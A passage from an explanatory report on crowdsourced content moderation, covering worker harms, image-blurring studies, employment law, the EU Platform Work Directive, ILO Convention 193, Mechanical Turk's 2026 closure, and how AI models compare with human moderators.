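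People disagreed more about higher pay. One worker earned about $12.50 an hour for this kind of task, and several suggested $30 to $50. Some designers feared that a premium would tempt people to ignore the warning, and one proposed not advertising the higher pay. A platform employee suggested letting workers choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same money. This gives workers a real alternative only if the platform has enough harmless work.

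The two studies explain how people think about warnings better than they show how common each view is. Eleven workers who agreed to discuss the subject can't represent a global workforce, and some were recruited through the task designers who took part.

### Tasks that mislead or exploit workers

All of these proposals depend on requesters describing their tasks honestly. In *Bad Job*, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino (2021), who worked for the US Federal Trade Commission, examined three smaller platforms where many requesters did not. For 30 days in February and March 2020, they used a program to collect the open listings on JobBoy, Microworkers and Minijobz, then checked by hand what work each of the 2,609 listings involved.

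| What the listing asked for | Listings |
|---|---|
| Influencing search results, for example by searching for a term and clicking a given link | 1,526 |
| Liking, sharing or following on social media | 1,300 |
| Giving personal information | 422 |
| Writing or rating reviews | 231 |
| Downloading or installing something | 122 |
| Marking emails as "not spam" | 65 |
| Creating online accounts and handing them over | 50 |

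Many listings fell into more than one category, and one requester posted over 40% of these overlapping listings on Microworkers. Some of the work could hurt workers directly. In about 3% of the listings seeking personal information, requesters asked for a photo ID, and in one they asked for bank details. Other listings used links that led workers to different pages, often with inaccurate instructions, so workers might be unable to prove they had finished. Download tasks paid the most, at an average of 90 cents, perhaps because workers were wary of them.

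The study has no category for moderation, so it provides no direct evidence about disturbing images. It does show what other tasks workers can get through the same kind of account. A worker might label spam for one requester, then earn 26 cents from another for marking an unwanted email as "not spam" in Gmail. The researchers left out four platforms that blocked automated collection, including Clickworker, and the mix of tasks may have changed since 2020. But a worker used to misleading listings has good reason to doubt a requester who promises that only a few pictures are unpleasant.

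### Blurring the images

A worker might be able to judge an image without seeing all of it. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, built a free tool that blurs an image and lets the worker reveal parts of it. They collected 785 sexual, violent and harmless images and planned an experiment, but when the paper was written they had run only a small pilot with harmless images.

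In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted nine images, three of each kind, using one of six designs. Two designs had a fixed blur. The other three blurred designs started with a strong blur, which the worker could reduce with a slider, clear in small patches by clicking, or lift temporarily by moving the mouse over part of the image.

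| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said the job would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

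The small differences in accuracy between the three adjustable designs and no blur could easily be due to chance. Completion times didn't differ significantly either. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, which produced significantly less emotional exhaustion than unblurred images. Clicking itself seems to have been tiresome.

The benefit to wellbeing is less certain than the effect on accuracy. Workers saw only six unpleasant images and then imagined how they would feel if this were their job. None of the adjustable designs significantly reduced workers' negative emotions at the time, although the slider increased positive ones. The groups may also have been small. Das and colleagues planned 100 responses per design, but the published percentages don't fit that number and could come from groups of 30 to 38.

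Larger and more recent experiments found no benefit from simpler changes to the image. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to see 32 images, mostly disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Anxiety rose by a similar amount in all three groups, and they had similar numbers of unwanted memories in the minutes afterwards. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may have cancelled out any protection. In a second experiment, 365 workers could choose the format, and 70% chose the originals. Those who chose blur or greyscale became just as anxious as the rest.

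Lewitzka and colleagues did not test the hover design, so it may still help, but blurring has not been proven to protect workers. Blurring is also useful only if workers can judge most images without uncovering the worst part. They will probably have to uncover an injury to tell whether it is real or staged.

Large companies had introduced similar tools before Das and colleagues published their results. Microsoft released video-moderation software with adjustable blur in January 2019, and Facebook announced in May that year that moderators could blur images and mute sound. Meta still offers blurring and greyscale, though a survey of moderators found that access varies. These tools are mainly for people with regular moderation jobs, and *Locating Risk* notes that crowd workers rarely have such protections. A requester could add them to a task page with the free software, but this is hardly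 worth the effort for a batch of 50 images.

### Following workers over time

Research on moderators' mental health is new, even for employees. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that aimed to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement on what to measure. Some studies have followed moderators over time. Gauthier and colleagues reassessed their Seattle participants after three months and found that negative thinking, stress and avoidant coping at the start predicted worse symptoms. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months.

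None of these studies followed crowd moderators over time. The blurring experiments on Mechanical Turk lasted about 15 to 35 minutes, and Qian and colleagues met each worker once. Lasting harm to crowd workers is plausible, given the evidence from employees and the worker who reported PTSD, but these studies can't show how often it happens or how much exposure it takes.

To answer those questions, a study would need a record of each worker's disturbing tasks across all requesters and platforms, which no requester has. Researchers could collect it by having volunteers install a browser plug-in like the one Hara and colleagues used to measure pay. Clinical interviews every few months would show whether the most exposed workers got worse, compared with people on the same sites who did only harmless tasks. The researchers would also need to keep in touch with workers who quit crowd work, because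 those whom the material hurt most may be the first to leave.

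## Who is legally responsible for the worker and the decision

A dating site that employs its own moderators owes them wages and a safe workplace, and it has to deal with any member whose photograph they wrongly remove. If the site hires crowd workers on demand instead, it still has to deal with the member, but often nobody has an employer's duties towards the worker.

### Four parties and three contracts

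Suppose a social media company pays a vendor to review reported photographs. The vendor is short of staff, so it posts some of the work on a crowd platform, where a worker judges 20 images. She has accepted the platform's terms, but she has no contract with the social media company and may not know its name.

| Party | What it usually owes the worker | What it answers for if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
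| Social media company | Nothing directly | The decision, to the user and to regulators |
| Vendor, acting as requester | The price of each answer it accepts | Any accuracy it promised its client |
| Crowd platform | Her earnings and use of her account, on its own terms | Usually nothing |
| Worker | – | Lost pay and a lower approval rate |

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the social media company to give a user reasons for removing a post and to handle complaints free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and software can't decide complaints alone. The company keeps all these duties even if it buys the original judgement from crowd workers. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from most lawsuits over what they leave up or take down, so a bad decision may drive a customer away but rarely leads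 to a court case.

### What contractor status removes

Mechanical Turk's terms described its workers as independent contractors, which in American law means people in business for themselves. *A Ghost Workers' Bill of Rights* (Friedland, Balkin and Montealegre, 2020) describes the protections they lack as a result. Federal minimum wage and overtime rules do not apply to them, and nobody has to provide them with health insurance or workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. The federal law that protects union organising also excludes contractors.

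For a moderator, the loss of injury cover may matter most. An employee who develops PTSD from the material can try to claim for treatment and lost wages, although many states restrict claims for purely psychological injuries. A crowd worker with the same illness normally pays for her own treatment. Friedland and colleagues add that platforms treat workers as customers, which leaves them with the legal rights of neither workers nor consumers.

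### Is a person who judges 20 images an employee?

Courts look at how the work is done to decide whether someone is an employee or a contractor, so a contract that calls them a contractor doesn't settle the question. American courts and agencies use several tests, and the same worker can be an employee under one and a contractor under another.

Under the *common-law control test*, a worker's status depends on how far the hirer directs the work. Our requester wrote the rules, set the time limit and can refuse the answers, all of which suggest employment. But the worker chose the task and when to do it, used her own computer and could have left after one image. For a job that lasts a few minutes, a court would probably call her a contractor.

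The *economic reality test* applies to the federal minimum wage. The statute defines "employ" to include "suffer or permit to work", which covers letting someone work as well as directing them. Matt Bodie's 2019 review of *Ghost Work* in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, suggests this phrase as a starting point for the new definition of employment that Gray and Suri called for but left vague. Under the test, courts ask whether the worker depends on the hirer for her living or runs her own business. They consider her investment, her skill, her chance of profit, how permanent the relationship is, and how central her work is to the hirer's business. A worker who judges images has invested little and can't raise her price, so she hardly resembles a business. But she doesn't depend for her living on a buyer who pays her 60 cents once. She would have a better case against the platform if she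 worked there full time.

California's *ABC test* instead presumes that the worker is an employee unless the hirer proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of the same kind. A dating site could dispute the first two points but would struggle to prove the third, since few people who judge pictures for three cents have their own moderation business. The law has many exemptions, but our worker has the best chance of being classed as an employee under this test.

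Winning would bring her only 25 cents, because in the earlier example she earned 60 cents in seven minutes, and the federal minimum wage for that time is 85 cents. Such claims make sense only when many workers join together. Christopher Otey brought a joint claim against CrowdFlower in 2012 for paying less than the minimum wage. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether its workers were employees.

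In December 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who did microtasks through an app was the platform's employee. He had completed 2,978 small jobs in 11 months, such as photographing product displays in shops. Although he was free to refuse any job, the court counted him as an employee because the platform's system of levels rewarded people for taking jobs continuously and following detailed instructions. The ruling helps regular workers much more than people who do only one batch.

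### The claim to be only an intermediary

Crowd platforms argue that they run a marketplace. The requester writes the task, sets the price and decides whether to accept the answer, while the worker decides whether to take the task. On this view, a platform doesn't employ its workers any more than an auction site employs the people who sell furniture on it. The argument has some merit, because on Mechanical Turk, Amazon didn't write the rules about nudity and didn't know whether a worker had applied them correctly.

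A platform does more than connect workers with customers. It calculates the approval rate that determines which tasks a worker can see, and it can close her account. Unlike a furniture seller, who sets her own price, a crowd worker can only accept or decline the price offered. Amazon refused to settle disputes over rejected work, even though it calculated the approval rates that those rejections lowered.

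The requester controls the task and the platform controls access to it, so a court that examines them one at a time may find that neither has enough control to be an employer, even though the worker is subject to both. Laws written for platform work address this partly by giving the platform duties whether or not it is an employer.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers paid work, online or in a particular place, that a platform organises with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making. The law firm Arthur Cox, in Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive*, confirms that this includes remote microtasks.

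The Directive applies to platforms anywhere in the world, but only for work that people do inside the EU. It covers a worker in Lisbon who judges photographs for an American platform, but it would not cover Kala, in Bangalore, even if the platform were in Berlin and every photograph showed a German. Much of the moderation of European posts takes place outside the EU, so the Directive does not cover it.

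The best-known rule for people who are covered is a *presumption of employment*. If a worker shows facts indicating that the platform directs and controls her, the law presumes that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides what counts as direction and control. The presumption doesn't automatically extend to tax or social security cases. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date. Someone who judges 20 images and never returns will probably remain self-employed in most countries.

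The rules on automated management are more useful to her, because they mostly protect self-employed people too:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- The platform must explain automated decisions and name a contact person who can discuss them.
- It must give written reasons for suspending an account or refusing to pay for work.
- Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them, and can ask the platform to send the data directly to someone else.

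The rule on suspensions would prevent software from cutting off a worker simply because a third requester had blocked her. It is less clear whether a requester who rejects an image and types "X" would have to give a better explanation, because the Directive places these duties on platforms, and on Mechanical Turk the requester made the decision. The right to take ratings elsewhere could help workers carry their record from one buyer to the next, and would have been valuable to European workers when Mechanical Turk closed.

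Some of the privacy rules limit proposals from earlier sections. A platform may not use automated systems to infer a worker's ethnicity or sexual orientation, so it couldn't guess her background to match her with posts about her community. It also may not use these systems to process data on her emotional or psychological state. This protects her from surveillance but rules out software that detects signs of distress. A platform could still count the violent images she had seen.

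The Directive also covers intermediaries, but only those that supply workers to a platform. If an outsourcing company does this, as one did for Kala, its workers must have the same protection as people who sign up directly, and a country may make both companies liable. In our example, the vendor buys answers from the platform instead of supplying it with workers. The vendor and the social media company behind it are both customers, so the rule applies to neither.

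### Which countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, EUobserver). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, on the Hungarian site 444).

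*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, left Lithuania out of its count. The two lists are compatible because Lithuania's parliament passed its law that afternoon, as ELTA reported in *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

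Haász reports that two other countries, Malta and Cyprus, already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how Germany's upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill a month before the deadline.

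The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Countries that act late risk fines. A directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't use it to sue a private platform until her country passes a law to implement it.

### What the International Labour Conference decided

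The International Labour Conference, the yearly meeting where governments, employers and unions set the ILO's standards, discussed platform work in 2025 and 2026. The European Commission's *ILO adopts first-ever convention on biological hazards and advances protection* (2025) explains that in June 2025 a majority chose to put the new rules in a *convention*, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, and a *recommendation*, which offers non-binding guidance. CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making* gives the result as 1,480 votes to 1,064, but ILO committees weight their votes, so these numbers aren't headcounts. That year's talks settled only about 15% of the text, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by Sangam Tripathy, an adviser to an Indian federation of drivers and delivery riders.

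On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Human Rights Watch lists content moderation among the kinds of online work the treaty covers. The delegates ran out of time for the recommendation, and Tripathy expects it to return in two or three years.

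The ILO's 2026 platform work convention covers self-employed workers as well as employees, but for work outside employment, governments only have to consider whether a minimum wage should apply. They must take measures against work-related illness for both groups. Workers may also leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, cites an online worker's exposure to harmful content as an example. This reading would help a moderator who wants to abandon a batch without losing her standing, but a platform could argue that no single picture is an imminent danger.

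The Convention protects workers against suspension less strongly than the EU Directive does. It allows software to close an account, after which the worker can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean review by a person who can reverse the decision. Tripathy considers the phrase vague and counts the article as a loss for workers.

Each country that ratifies the Convention must apply it to platforms and intermediaries that operate in its territory, and to platform workers who work there. If India ratified it, the Convention could protect Kala, which the EU Directive cannot do. Under another article, the law governing her contract should "preferably" be that of the country where she works, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise, "taking into account the contractual arrangements".

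Tripathy argues that this wording lets a platform's contract override local protection. For example, a platform's terms could require a worker in Nairobi to go to a court in California to recover 60 cents. De Stefano replies that the clause can't be allowed to have that effect, because a separate article provides for easy access to effective remedies for workers, and a lawsuit abroad over 60 cents is not an effective remedy. This is a sensible reading of the two articles together, but courts may not adopt it. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, notes that the article on governing law was negotiated behind closed doors, so there is little record of what the negotiators meant. A country that wants to protect its online workers would do better to write the rule into its own law.

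ILO Convention No. 193 binds only the countries that ratify it, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains. A government that ratifies it can still exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature arise", provided that it consults employers and unions and gives its reasons. Microtask workers scattered across several countries would be an obvious group to exclude.

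### What very large platforms must report

The Digital Services Act also requires companies to publish information about their moderators. The fullest duties apply to *very large online platforms*, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year, each one must report:

- how many people it dedicates to moderation for the EU, broken down by official EU language
- their qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they receive
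- how accurate its automated moderation is in each language

The accuracy figures cover only software. A platform doesn't have to publish how often its human moderators are wrong, so the reports can't show whether crowd workers make more mistakes than a vendor's staff.

The Act also lets a platform report a single total of moderators for each language, without showing how many are its own employees, work for a vendor or take tasks on demand. On-demand workers may not appear in the total, because it is hard to call someone who judges 20 images "dedicated" to moderation. YouTube left such workers out of the review workforce it planned for 2018.

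Even a company that wanted to include crowd workers in its report would have to decide how to count them. At 12 seconds an image, 600 people who judge 20 images each do a total of 40 hours of work. A headcount would add 600 moderators to the report, which would make the workforce look far larger than it is. Counting full-time posts would add only one for that week and leave nearly everyone who did the work out of the count. Reporting the number of decisions made by each type of worker would be more informative, and a company that pays by the image already has that number.

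Smaller services have to describe the training and help they give their moderators but, unlike larger ones, don't have to say how many moderators they have. The smallest firms are exempt altogether. A medium-sized dating site, which has more reason than Meta to buy judgements in small batches, can therefore do so without the public learning of it.

### Voluntary codes and scores

Platforms could improve conditions without waiting for a law. Friedland and colleagues propose guaranteed minimum pay even for work a requester finds unsatisfactory, a pay floor of $7.25 an hour, mentoring for new workers, and a limit of perhaps 20 hours a week on disturbing tasks. A single platform could adopt the first three, but the limit on hours would work only if platforms shared records.

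Three German platforms, including Clickworker, signed a code of conduct for paid crowdsourcing in 2015, promising fair pay and clear tasks. More platforms joined, and in 2017 they set up an office with the union IG Metall to settle disputes with workers. A worker can contest a rejected batch there. But Clickworker had the highest rejection rate in the ILO's survey earlier that year, before the office opened. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the code.

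Fairwork puts pressure on platforms by publishing scores out of ten, based on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Platforms must supply evidence that they meet a standard to earn a point, so scores are harder to fake than promises. Most of the large online platforms it examined didn't ensure a minimum wage, which suggests that publishing scores has not been enough to change pay across the industry. Some platforms may have improved because of their scores, but testing this would require comparing them over several years with similar platforms that Fairwork had not scored.

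Turkopticon is the best evidence that reputation can affect behaviour. Its ratings worked because workers saw them while choosing a task. A Fairwork score is more likely to reach journalists and corporate buyers, and it will change a platform's behaviour only if some of those buyers will pay more for moderation from platforms that score well.

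## Whether better AI ends the demand for on-demand moderators

Better pay and legal protection help moderators only if companies still want to hire them. Gray and Suri predicted in 2019 that companies would keep needing people however good AI became. They called their argument the "paradox of automation's last mile", where the last mile is whatever people can do that software still can't. It goes like this:

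1. Software takes over the routine cases and leaves the ones it can't settle.
2. People settle those, because that takes broad knowledge of the world.
3. Engineers train the software on people's answers, and that particular work dries up.
4. Companies use the better software for something more ambitious, which throws up hard cases of a new kind.
5. Each job is temporary, but another one follows it.

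In one of Gray and Suri's examples, social media companies faced little demand to moderate until the web became mainstream, and then they had more posts than their automated tools could handle. Workers like Joan and Kala made those tools better but not perfect. Gray and Suri contrast this work with the board game Go, in which a program beat the world champion in 2017. The rules of Go are fixed, whereas new slang or a hurricane can change what a post means overnight.

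The argument depends on somebody paying a person to settle the hard cases. A platform could instead let the software guess, or leave a doubtful post up and wait for complaints. The argument also generalises from history, and Gray and Suri are inconsistent about how far it holds. They write that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans", but also that nobody can be sure whether software will ever cover the last mile.

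Even if they are right, it follows only that some human work will remain, not that there will be a lot of it or that platforms will buy it from an anonymous crowd. Suppose a service gets a million posts a day and its software refers 5% of them to people, who make 50,000 judgements. If the software improves until it refers only 0.5%, the service needs ten times as many posts to keep the same people busy. The posts it still refers would also be the hardest, and crowd workers did badly on hard posts in the experiment with misogynistic tweets.

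### How Amazon closed Mechanical Turk

On 30 June 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers from 30 July, though existing customers could continue to use it. About twenty Amazon cloud products entered this "maintenance mode" together, according to *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026), a list by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) quoted a worker on Reddit who compared the marketplace to "an old friend well past their expiration date".

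On 25 August, news broke that the site would close on 30 September. Kauffman (2026) had joined it in 2015, when an illness meant she had to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. In 2020 she became an organiser with Turkopticon, the group that grew out of the website for rating requesters. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, she reports that Amazon showed a banner about the closure to only a fraction of workers and requesters, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from each other. A bulk email on 27 August thanked workers for "helping shape the crowdsourcing space" and urged them to update their payment details. By then, they had about a month to find other work.

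Kauffman objects that Amazon could build a business on these workers and then abandon them, since the United States has no comprehensive federal law to protect them. She rejects the idea that they freely chose low pay, because many were carers or had disabilities and, like her, had no real alternative. Amazon Mechanical Turk's FAQ page told workers to confirm by 30 October how they wanted to receive their final payments. An update dated 12 November, after that deadline had passed, extended it to 30 November.

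Reports differ about Augmented AI and Ground Truth, the two Amazon services through which companies could send images to Mechanical Turk workers for review or labelling. SiliconANGLE suggested in July that Ground Truth would replace the marketplace, but Amazon had closed Ground Truth to new customers in the same announcement. According to the FAQ page, the closure "also applies to" both services, but the next sentence clarifies that only the option of using Mechanical Turk workers has gone.

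| Amazon product | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | No new customers from 30 July; closed on 30 September |
| Augmented AI | No new customers from 30 July; existing ones continue, without Mechanical Turk workers |
| Ground Truth | The same as Augmented AI |
| Ground Truth Plus, a managed labelling service | Ended on 30 June |
| Batch image moderation in Rekognition, Amazon's classifier | No new customers from 30 April; existing ones continue |

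AWS confirms the July date for that service in *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* and promises no new features. AWS (2026) announced the change to Rekognition in a notice.

Amazon's only stated reason for closing Mechanical Turk was "an assessment" of its services. The common explanation that workers had moved to rival data-labelling firms comes from Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, who told CNBC that the site had been in decline for years. In October, in the magazine In These Times, she named Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the firms gaining ground (*What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*). Pawloski was well placed to see where her colleagues went, but not to know why Amazon closed the site.

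The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) offers another explanation for the closure, that computers can now do jobs that were once easy only for people. That may well be part of the reason. But some insurance and travel companies were still buying work on the site and had 35 days to find a replacement. Beneath the closure banner, the site's homepage still listed moderating content among the things people do "much more effectively than computers". Amazon was also retreating from one of its own automated moderation features that year. The closure looks more like Amazon dropping products it no longer wanted to invest in than proof that AI had replaced crowd moderators.

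### Models against professional reviewers

Language models match or beat crowd workers on many labelling tasks, according to research cited in *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025). But most of that research used simple labels, and professional reviewers are harder to match than crowd workers.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with human reviewers for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. The study used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in a dozen languages, with about a third in English. Reviewers and models judged at most the first minute of each video, checking for one category that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; or children's content.

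| Reviewer | Flagged videos that were risky | Risky videos flagged | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 98% | 97% | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 28 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 31 cents |

The cheapest models cost less than both crowd workers and professionals. Through Amazon's Augmented AI, a buyer paid at least 4.2 cents for one worker's answer about one image, including Amazon's standard fee. Using Gemini to assess up to a minute of video, with its sound and text, cost less than half as much.

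The seemingly small gap in accuracy would matter more on a real service, where few videos are risky. More than half of Zefr's videos were risky. If 50 videos in 1,000 were risky and the error rates stayed roughly the same, professionals and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite would each catch about 48 of the 50. But the professionals would wrongly flag about 23 harmless videos, and Gemini about 164.

The professionals' score probably overstates their accuracy, because their own labels served as the right answers and a senior colleague checked only a sample. They also made mistakes that the models didn't. One reviewer passed a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models in the study correctly flagged.

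The models often made mistakes because they misunderstood context. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn-care company. GPT-4o missed 36% of the risky videos about death, injury and war. The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap.

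Hate speech is harder, and Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested models on an ordinary day's posts. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from September 2022 in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. On average across the languages, only 0.29% were hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, could catch a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. Specialised classifiers had the same problem, mistaking swearing for hatred and flagging people quoting abuse. Performance was especially poor in the non-European languages.

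Labs have released stronger models since, so this result doesn't show what the best software can do now. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement among people, who agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. But a platform that checks every post may prefer a small, cheap model to the best one, and small models still vary widely. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark from September, gpt-5.4-mini left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged, while Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything.

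The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested were much better at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful than at deciding which ones were. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a million tweets, a person who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22, compared with one in 345 if she read tweets at random.

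On this evidence, some human work remains, because somebody has to read what the software ranks highly. Better models will shrink that job. Other jobs, such as deciding what a new rule means or checking a sample of automated decisions, depend less on how good the software is. European Union law also prevents platforms from leaving users' complaints entirely to software.

### When workers ask a model

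A buyer who pays for human judgement may get a model's answer instead. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, which estimated that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers relied on AI for their tasks. Those workers were summarising text, which takes longer by hand than clicking "hateful" or "harmless", so the share among moderators could be lower.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowds, and 44% had noticed workers using language models at least once. The share of answers written with their help could be much smaller or, if workers hide it well, larger. Nearly all the researchers who noticed it had expected it, but half had been unsure what precautions to take.

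Researchers most often detected workers' use of AI from a distinctive writing style or a suspiciously quick answer. Neither sign helps much in moderation, because a decision made with a single click has no writing style and practised workers also answer quickly. A model would also pass the easy test questions that buyers use to catch careless workers.

Giving the same task to several workers helps most when their errors are independent, so it helps less when they rely on the same model. Suppose three workers and a popular model are each right 80% of the time. If the workers judge for themselves, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them copy the model, its answer always wins, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. If each worker has a 46% chance of copying, the majority is right about 85% of the time on average, and the buyer loses nearly half of the benefit of asking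 three people.

If a better model is right 90% of the time and two of the three workers copy it, their majority answer is also right 90% of the time, slightly better than three people working alone. The buyer loses no accuracy but pays three people for an answer it could have bought directly from the model for a fraction of the price.

The buyer also loses the independent check it was paying for. A dating site sends a photograph to people because its own classifier had low confidence, and a similar model may have low confidence or be wrong for the same reason. If all three workers consult that model, their answers will match and the buyer will probably trust them. Weighting workers by estimated skill can make this worse, because the workers who copy the same model would get the most weight. If the answers become training labels, the site's classifier learns the other model's mistakes.

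### How many moderators platforms will pay for

Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply that people could still have a lot of moderation to do. Users posted roughly 78 million original tweets in a day in the eight languages studied. Reading the top-scoring 3.2% at 15 seconds each would take about 1,300 eight-hour shifts a day, and reviewers would still find only about half of the hateful tweets.

Twitter was doing far less than this, as about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted. The researchers then simulated a service in which moderators review the highest-ranked tweets soon after they appear, using the staffing levels the company later reported. In the simulation, moderators prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could achieve a high level of protection in German, while Arabic would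 need at least ten times as many for a comparable result. The simulation deliberately assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so these staffing needs are upper estimates.

The company could have afforded more review, at least in some languages. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of exposure in German would have cost about $21 million a year, while the German law then in force allowed fines of up to €50 million. The cost would have been about 1.3% of the company's global revenue for English but 7.9% for all eight languages together, which is a lot for a company to spend voluntarily.

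Companies have been cutting human moderation. Tonneau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 as it shifted towards AI moderation. They also note that platforms often present cuts in human review as protecting free expression, and cite Meta's January 2025 announcement *More speech and fewer mistakes*. In June 2026, Hutchinson reported a much deeper cut, Meta's plan to replace 90% of its content review staff with AI. Meta's partners employed 15,000 reviewers in early 2022, and a 90% cut to that number would leave 1,500.

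Tonneau and colleagues argue that dropping human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. The error rates they measured support this for the models they tested, but they did not measure what happened at Meta or TikTok after the cuts, and a company's internal software may be better than anything they could test. The cuts show how much human judgement these companies want to pay for. There are enough difficult posts to keep a large workforce busy, but the paid workforce is shrinking and will probably keep shrinking unless regulators make missing abuse cost companies more than employing moderators.

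The new tasks expected under the last-mile argument seem to exist, though many are outside moderation. The Next Web reports that the market for labelled training data has grown. This growth fits Gray and Suri's prediction for human work as a whole, but it doesn't help a moderator who can't get the new jobs.

### Whether specialists replace the crowd

Many of the growing firms focus on AI training, evaluation and specialist feedback, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*. The Next Web describes them as selling "curated workforces and expert annotation", whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks for a few cents each. Neither report mentions these firms deciding live moderation cases, so it is uncertain how much of the moderation work done by Mechanical Turk's workers they have taken over.

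A buyer can hire people briefly and still learn a good deal about their skill. Hakimi and colleagues tested and hired German speakers on Prolific, and the workers' majority verdicts usually matched the expert's. But each worker judged well over a thousand comments, so the 50-comment test was a small part of the work, whereas it would have made no sense for a batch of 20.

Platforms can spread the cost of testing over many buyers, but only if each specialist gets enough work. Suppose it costs $50 to check that a specialist knows Nigerian Pidgin and can apply a typical hate-speech policy. The check adds one cent to the cost of each judgement if she makes 5,000 of them, but a dollar if she makes only 50. A firm that vets specialists therefore has a reason to offer them longer engagements, or to charge a price worth paying only for difficult posts. It would also need to keep records of how well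 they judge such posts.

The prediction that platforms will keep buying moderation from an anonymous crowd is the weakest of the three. A model now costs less than the crowd did for easy pictures. When a post is hard to judge, the buyer needs to know who is answering. Having several workers judge the same post is a poorer substitute for that knowledge when several of them may be consulting the same model. A small site may still use a crowd platform because it has no vendor and no engineers to set up anything else.

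The best remaining reason to hire unvetted workers is a sudden need that no vetted pool can meet. If violence breaks out in a region whose language the platform's specialists don't speak and its models handle badly, the company may need dozens of local readers by evening. It could recruit them through an open call, but it would have very little time to check who could do the job or which side of the conflict they were on.
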